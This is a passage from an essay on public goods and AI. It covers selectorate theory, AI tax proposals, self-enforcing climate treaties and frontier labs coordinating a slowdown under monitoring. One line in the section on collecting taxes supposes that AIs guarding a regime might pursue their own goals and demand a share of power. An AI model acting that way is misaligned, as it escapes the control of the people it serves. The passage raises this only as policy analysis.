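But that explains only why voters might want public goods, not why a leader would supply them. To explain the leader's choice, Goldstein and Salib use *selectorate theory*, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in 2003. The *selectorate* is everyone with a role in choosing the leader. The *winning coalition* is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy, this coalition is about half the voters, while in a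 dictatorship it may be a few generals and officials.

Suppose a leader has 1,000 units to spend in a country of 1,000 people, and could spend them all on a public good worth 5 units to each person. A leader who needs ten supporters can instead pay them 100 each, which they much prefer. A leader who needs 501 supporters can pay each only about 2, so the public good is the better way to keep them. Above 200 supporters, the leader does better by providing the public good, even without caring about anyone's welfare.

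The size of the coalition relative to the selectorate also matters. If a leader needs ten supporters and could draw them from a thousand people, a supporter who defects to a rival probably won't get a place in the rival's coalition. Because of that risk, supporters stay loyal for small payments, and the leader can keep the rest of the money.

Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues compared many countries and found that those with larger coalitions provided more public goods. In 2008, Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued that the statistical method left out the effects of other features of democracy, and reported that many of the results disappeared when they corrected it. Bueno de Mesquita's group accepted part of the criticism, ran new tests, and found the predicted effect for 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. Such comparisons can't rule out that richer or more trusting societies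 have both larger coalitions and better services.

Thomas Fujiwara's (2015) study of Brazil comes closer to an experiment. In 1998, larger towns voted on machines, while smaller ones still used paper ballots that many less-educated people filled in wrongly. The machines in effect gave the vote to about a tenth of the electorate. Spending on health care rose, and less-educated mothers had fewer underweight babies. This is good evidence that leaders respond when their electorate grows. However, health care isn't strictly a public good, because a clinic can turn patients away.

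Under the theory, leaders have less reason to fund goods that take a long time to pay off, such as research, because these goods win them few supporters before the next election. A leader's supporters also all live in one country, so even a leader who needs all of them will ignore benefits to foreigners.

Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why the theory should fail in the far future, but aligned AI might shrink the winning coalition. Leaders today depend on soldiers, police and tax officials, who can refuse orders. A leader with obedient AI to do all that work would need support from fewer people and, according to the theory, would supply fewer public goods. Elections might also stop working if AI systems could vote, because whoever bought the most computing power could create the most voters. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying the vote to AIs that merely follow a particular person's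 wishes, or capping AIs' share of the vote.

### Paying for what other people want

Forethought concedes that a government taxes some people for goods they don't care about, while the goods that a minority wants may get nothing. The main advantage of voluntary contracts, when they work, is that they avoid this unfairness. A government can reduce it by compensating the losers, but it has to identify them, and everyone has a reason to claim to be one. Another answer, which Anomaly discusses, is to judge the rules instead of each decision. Cleo loses from one project under equal shares, but she could still agree to the rule if she expected to be in Ada's position about as often as in her own, though an owner with permanently unusual values can't expect that.

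Compulsion can also produce too much of a good. Suppose each of ten districts can have a project that costs the national treasury 10 and is worth 6 to the district. Each district pays a tenth of the cost in taxes, so a representative who wins a project gains the district 5. If all ten representatives succeed, each district pays 10 and gets a project worth 6. Anomaly describes members of the US Congress as behaving this way, and adds that politicians tend to favour their most powerful constituents. An owner's AI could read every line of a budget with little effort, which would make such projects easier to spot, but the districts' AIs would also be better at winning them.

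A few large owners might capture the government completely. A 2025 paper on "gradual disempowerment" raises one version of this fear, that a state funded by taxes on AI instead of its citizens' work will lose interest in representing them, as some oil states have. Goldstein and Salib reject the comparison because the rulers of those states own the oil themselves and need few people to sell it. They argue that if private citizens owned the AI, the state would depend on those citizens to run it and pay their taxes, and the citizens could threaten to stop.

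This is reassuring only if many people own AI. If one company owns nearly all of it, only that company can make the threat. Goldstein and Salib think voters could then easily regulate the company heavily or seize its wealth, which assumes that the company couldn't stop them.

### Whether a state could still collect

Advanced AI could make taxes harder to collect, even if voters and leaders wanted to collect them. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that taxes on labour currently provide about three-quarters of US federal revenue. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) show that the most a labour tax can raise, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share of income approaches one. They would rely mainly on taxing consumption at first, and they also favour taxes on *rents*, which are returns above what makes an investment worthwhile. Taxing rents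 doesn't discourage investment.

An owner whose AI is good at finding loopholes may be able to disguise consumption as a business expense, or rents as ordinary returns. Physical assets are harder to shield from tax, because land can't leave the country and a large data center is easy to find. But owners choose where to build the next data center, and US states already compete for them by exempting them from taxes. If moving costs an owner 5% of its holdings, a government can't take much more than that 5% on top of what the owner would pay elsewhere. How far governments can stop undercutting one another depends on the agreements they make.

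An owner might also use its AI to resist taxation by force. Goldstein and Salib draw on Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory that the rich accept democracy, and the taxes that come with it, because they fear revolution. If AI made revolution impossible, the rich would lose this reason to accept them. Goldstein and Salib reply that new weapons might make ordinary people more dangerous, and that the AIs guarding a regime might have their own goals and demand a share. The second reply doesn't help if the AIs are aligned, because they will do whatever their user wants. A state can therefore tax the largest owners only if it keeps more force than they have or prevents any of them from becoming that strong.

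### Proposals to tax AI wealth

In 2026, American politicians proposed many ways to tax AI companies or give the public a share in them. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, and the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) describe several of the plans below. (A token is the small unit of data in which AI models process text.)

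| Proposal | What the government would take | What it would pay for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Bernie Sanders's AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | Half the stock of leading AI companies, once | Dividends, education, health care, housing | Bill, not law as of late August 2026 |
| House bill by Jacobs, Casar and Foushee | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, rising with unemployment | Jobs in construction, infrastructure and care | Introduced in August 2026 |
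| Senator Ron Wyden's data center plan | Existing tax breaks, plus a new excise tax | Partly help for displaced workers | Draft from August 2026 |
| President Trump's equity stakes | Shares that companies agree to give up | Not specified | Under discussion, no details as of July 2026 |

Senator Mark Kelly's 2025 plan for an "AI Horizon Fund" leaves the choice of tax open, as the Tax Foundation notes. Some industry leaders support the general idea. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Britain has started a £500 million fund, but it invests in AI companies to reduce dependence on foreign ones. In August, the British MP Liam Byrne called for a fund that would share the gains from AI (*A Piece of the Machine*, 2026).

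Hardly any of this money is meant for global public goods. Dividends and jobs go to particular people, and the benefits of schools and housing stay mostly within the country. The plans would spread holdings more widely, which affects who has a vote or a stake, but they wouldn't by themselves fund asteroid defence or basic research.

The revenue could be large enough to do so. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* estimates the value of the stake that Sanders wants at $7 trillion. Paying out 2% of that each year would provide $140 billion, over three times the yearly cost of the package of protections that Shulman and Thornley recommend for the United States.

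The best tax depends on whether the aim is to raise money or to slow AI down. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* points out that a tax that sharply reduces AI use will raise little revenue, while one that raises a lot probably won't slow AI much. A tax on the computing power used for training might still be worthwhile for existential security if it discouraged dangerous projects, even if it raised almost nothing. For raising revenue, Korinek and Lockwood prefer token taxes on consumers to taxes on computing hardware, because hardware taxes discourage useful investment. They would exempt businesses from token taxes for the same reason.

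Sanders's levy is closer to a tax on existing capital. In theory this is very efficient, because owners can't undo investments they have already made. Korinek and Lockwood nevertheless consider such taxes impractical, because investors know that a government which has taken half of a company once may do it again. The companies or their shareholders might also challenge the law in court. The LPE Project argues that a tax paid in stock is legal, citing a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore the shared oyster beds.

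A government that owns stakes in AI companies also gains when they grow. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. The American Action Forum fears that a government with such stakes would protect established firms from competitors. The government might also become reluctant to impose costly safety rules on the companies it owns. Public ownership would also make the state more like an oil state, because it would directly own the source of its income. Goldstein and Salib mention Norway, where the government still answers to voters even though the state controls most of the oil wealth, but Norway already had a working democracy when it found the oil.

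Sanders's bill is meant to address this through the fund's governance. A seven-member commission would control the shares, with no more than four members from one party. According to Reason (2026), the government's representatives on company boards could vote only to advance certain aims, including public safety, fair competition and the companies' solvency. These aims can conflict, so the representatives would have to decide how much profit to give up for safety. In June, Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

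## Agreements among powers with no government above them

No government can tax the United States or China, and if AI made some private owners as strong as states, no government could tax them either. Such powers can provide global public goods together only by agreement. Each is free to refuse to sign, and a country that has signed can usually give notice and leave. An injured member can go to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can force the offender to defend itself there or accept a punishment. An agreement therefore has to be *self-enforcing*, meaning each member must do at least as well by staying as by leaving, given how the others would respond.

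### Small treaties and shallow ones

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked how much treaties can achieve when no government can enforce them. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, published a worked example of his model with ten identical countries. Cutting pollution by q units costs a country 0.125q², and every country gains 10 for each unit that any country cuts. A country acting alone cuts 40 units. Treaty members take one another's benefits into account, so each member cuts more as the treaty grows, while each outsider still cuts 40.

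| Members | Each member cuts | Each member's gain | Each outsider's gain | World total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A treaty of three is stable. Each member gets 4,600 and would get the same if it left and became an outsider to a treaty of two. A fourth country would get 5,600 by joining but 6,200 by staying out. The treaty of three captures about 12% of the possible gain from cooperation. With 100 countries, the same formulas still give a treaty of three, which captures about 0.1% of the possible gain.

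The result depends on how a member expects the others to respond if it leaves. In Ray and Vohra's similar example, eight regions could all cooperate because if one left, the others would split up too. Here the remaining members stay together and cut a little less, which punishes the one that left only mildly.

All ten countries could instead join an agreement that requires smaller cuts. Suppose they agree on a fixed cut, and the other nine keep to it if one country leaves and goes back to cutting 40.

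| Agreed cut | Each country's gain if all comply | Extra gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 7,200 | 200 |
| 200 | 15,000 | 3,200 |
| 400 | 20,000 | 16,200 |

A shallow treaty that requires 80 units from every country produces a total of 72,000, more than the three keen members achieve. It still needs a small penalty for leaving. Raising the requirement from 200 to 400 units adds 5,000 to each country's gain but 13,000 to the temptation to leave.

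The other nine could punish a deserter by cutting less themselves. In the shallow treaty, each would have to cut about 2 units less and would lose about 160. In the deepest one, each would have to cut 180 units less and would lose 2,250, so they would probably rather leave the deserter unpunished. Barrett concludes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that cooperation is often hardest when it would bring the largest gains, because those imposing the necessary penalties would lose too much by carrying them out.

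In theory, patient countries that deal with each other indefinitely can sustain any level of cooperation by threatening to end it. Barrett replies that this assumes they can't renegotiate, and in practice they often do. If they can renegotiate, three or more countries may be unable to sustain full cooperation.

The size of the leading power also affects the choice between a small treaty and a shallow one. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) models a leading state that decides how much effort to demand from its partners. A very large leader forms a narrow coalition of heavy contributors, while a smaller one accepts a broad coalition that contributes less. The model suggests that fewer countries would take part if AI made one power much larger than the rest.

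### Why Montreal worked and Kyoto did not

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on greenhouse gas emissions but achieved very little. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) compares the two closely.

The Montreal Protocol set permanent limits for every country, with easier limits at first for poor countries. Rich countries financed a fund to cover poor countries' costs, which had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. The Kyoto Protocol limited only the emissions of industrialized countries, and only for five years. The United States stayed out. Canada joined, but by 2005 its emissions were 30% above its target.

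The Kyoto Protocol had a penalty on paper. A country that exceeded its emissions limit by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 in the next period. But the country had to consent to its next limit, so it could ask for one generous enough to cancel the penalty. It could also withdraw, as Canada eventually did.

Members of the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, agreed to ban trade with non-members in the chemicals and in products containing them. The threat was credible because the members' own cuts would achieve less if production moved to countries outside the treaty (*leakage*), which gave them a reason to carry out the ban. They never had to do so, and when Russia looked likely to break the rules, an implicit threat to restrict its trade was enough.

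Barrett considers the trade ban the main incentive to join. The payments mattered too, partly because they made it fair to threaten poor countries with it. But he argues payments alone can do little, because rich countries can also free-ride on one another's contributions to the fund.

It is hard to say how much of Montreal's success is due to its design, because other conditions also favored it. Ozone loss threatened many deaths from skin cancer, replacing the chemicals was fairly cheap, and the companies that made them were best placed to sell the replacements. There is also little direct evidence of what the treaty's threat achieved, since nobody carried it out. Still, one study that Barrett cites found that the treaty had already cut greenhouse gas emissions by four times as much as Kyoto aimed to.

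Europe has tried making its climate promises depend on what others do. In 2007 the European Union pledged to cut emissions by 20% by 2020, or by 30% if other industrialized countries matched it. Those countries had turned down similar European offers in 1992 and 1997. A country that refused would still benefit from the 20% cut, so Europe was threatening to withhold only a third of the 30% cut it had offered.

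Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, but each chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

### Charging outsiders at the border

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a club of countries that penalizes free-riders. Members agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, whether or not the goods have anything to do with carbon. The tariff makes membership more like a club good, although the climate itself remains a public good.

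Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and tested different carbon prices and tariffs. Without a tariff, no stable club did much more than its members would have done anyway. At $25 a tonne, a tariff of about 2% was enough to bring every region in. At $50, the club needed a tariff of 5% or more, and at $100 even a 10% tariff failed to hold a large club together.

The ten-country example suggests why. A tariff costs an outsider about the same whatever carbon price the club sets, but the savings from staying out grow roughly with the square of the price. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does anything close to the $1,207 of damage that Bilal and Känzig estimate, a modest tariff can't sustain a carbon price that matches the damage. Nordhaus also wanted trade law to forbid retaliation against the club, and that change would itself require an agreement.

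The European Union now has a border charge, but it is a different instrument. Since January 1, 2026, importers of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity have owed a charge for the emissions from making them, though they can't buy the certificates to pay it until February 2027. If a foreign producer's emissions match the EU's benchmark, the importer pays for only 2.5% of them in 2026. That share rises to 100% in 2034 as European producers lose their free allowances.

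Europe's carbon border charge is meant to stop leakage. A country that exports little steel or cement to Europe can free-ride on European cuts and pay almost nothing. The charge does give other governments one reason to act, because importers can deduct a carbon price already paid in the country of origin. A government that taxes its own exporters keeps money that would otherwise go to Europe. Barrett warned that calculating the emissions behind each traded product would be very hard. AI could help with that, but more accurate accounting wouldn't make the charge a penalty for staying out.

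### AI developers as a present case

A company that slows its AI development may lose customers and investors to its rivals, while any reduction in the risk of catastrophe protects everybody. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to a prisoner's dilemma. The comparison fits only companies that would rather have everyone slow down than have no one slow down. A company that considers the risk small, or expects to win the race, may not want a deal.

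On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. The signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi stresses that they wanted to prepare for a possible slowdown and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Signing therefore required very little sacrifice from their employers.

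Amodei (2026) goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His November plan calls for a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He rejects a general pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

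Anthropic has started with a shorter wait of its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, which is weak evidence that investors didn't expect the delay to cost much.

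Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a wait of 14 days per model generation absurdly short. If six more generations follow once AI begins to improve itself rapidly, as he supposes, the waits would total 84 days, compared with 12 to 18 months under the proposed law. The theory of free-riding predicts roughly this gap for a company acting alone.

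Amodei does describe one private reward for caution, a selective incentive in Olson's sense. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practices. This incentive probably works best for practices that companies would rather adopt than lose good staff, and Amodei now thinks that companies must also slow down.

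In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal, for evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, with proof of adequate safeguards required before anyone passes each limit. They suggest measuring this with *perplexity*, which tracks how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair if each company judges its own safeguards, but too harsh if someone independent judges them.

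On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The declaration promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common risk limits, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Its commitments are weak, and participation is also limited because the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

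| | Who pays | Who is bound | What others can check | Cost of staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July letter | Governments, for developing tools | Nobody | Nothing yet | None |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | Anthropic, as an experiment | Whether it uses the model early, if evaluators have access | None |
| Amodei's proposed law | Frontier companies | Companies under US law | Risk assessments, test results, conduct inside the company | Legal penalties at home, none for foreign rivals |
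| OpenAI's limits | Companies that reach a limit | Companies that agree | Capability and safeguards | None, unless governments enforce the limits |
| Paris Call | Signers, very little | Six countries and ten companies, loosely | Some tests and incident reports | None |

Only the proposed law would put companies at a disadvantage for staying out, and it would affect only those within reach of the US government. Its prospects may improve when Democrats take control of Congress in January, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, says the White House may not welcome it.

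### Cartels and regulatory capture

Companies that agree to slow down together may also break the law, because an agreement among competitors to delay better products looks a lot like a cartel, whatever its purpose. In September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a call for AI companies to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify. This is the kind of direct agreement that raises the legal problem.

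On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that imposed the same delay on every company would avoid much of the antitrust difficulty, because the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything.

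Critics suspect that the companies want protection from competition. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) includes a demand that the companies stop pretending they need antitrust law suspended so they can "form a cartel". David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, calls Amodei's November plan *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks thinks the companies can slow down without asking for anything in return, and that product liability should discipline them.

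Each company can slow down alone, but free-riding is the reason to expect it to do too little. Liability would help with ordinary harms, because a company that has to pay for damage has a selfish reason to prevent it. It would help much less with existential security, since a company can't pay out more than it owns and nobody could sue it after an extinction.

Sacks has a better case on the details. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) describes his October warning that a bill drafted by Anthropic would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as a frontier system, and would eventually cover much smaller companies. A fixed threshold does cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. Legislators could avoid this by raising the threshold as the best models grow.

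Some supporters of regulation are suspicious too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and would keep its lead if every company waited 90 days. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but would not leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

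That seems the right response, because a company can profit from a rule that also protects everyone. The chemical companies profited from selling replacements under the Montreal Protocol, and the ozone layer still benefited. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture. His best evidence against them would be rules written by someone else that burden the leading company at least as much as its smaller rivals.

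### What monitoring can and cannot do

A company can't verify a rival's slowdown by watching its products, because the rival may use its best models internally for months before releasing them. Evaluators inside the company can see more. In October, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto the reports. AI inspectors could read every training log and, to protect the company's secrets, report only whether it had kept its promise, though they would still miss a data center they hadn't been told about.

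The benefit of faster detection depends on the good. Suppose the figures for the ten countries are yearly and each country has agreed to cut 400 units. A country that secretly cuts only 40 gains 16,200 a year. If the others find out and end cooperation permanently, it loses 16,200 a year. At a discount rate of 5%, cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for about 14 years. Governments can already notice missing climate cuts much sooner than that. The threat to end cooperation is doubtful, because carrying it out would leave each of the other nine countries with 3,800 a year, when they could have 16,600 by continuing to cooperate without the cheat.

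Detection matters much more in a race to build AI, where a few months of hidden work might give a company or state a lead that others couldn't close. Good monitoring could also reassure those who would slow down if they knew their rivals were doing the same. Their AI systems could then make each slowdown depend on the others, as in the conditional contracts described earlier.

But a power can free-ride without cheating, by openly declining to sign or by withdrawing, and monitoring would then reveal nothing new. Barrett argues that a treaty that can deter countries from staying out can easily deter them from breaking its rules too. Deterring violations isn't enough to keep members in, though, since a member that would certainly get caught can withdraw first.

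AI developers might be able to copy Montreal's solution. If one group slowed down, it would lose customers to those that didn't, so it would have a strong reason to punish outsiders. It could refuse to sell them advanced chips or to let them sell AI services in its markets. The United States already restricts chip exports to China, and Amodei wants to keep those restrictions while seeking Chinese cooperation on safety. However, restrictions that stay in place whether or not China slows down give it no reason to do so. Offering chips in return for a verified slowdown would give China a reason, but it would keep the chips if it later left the agreement.
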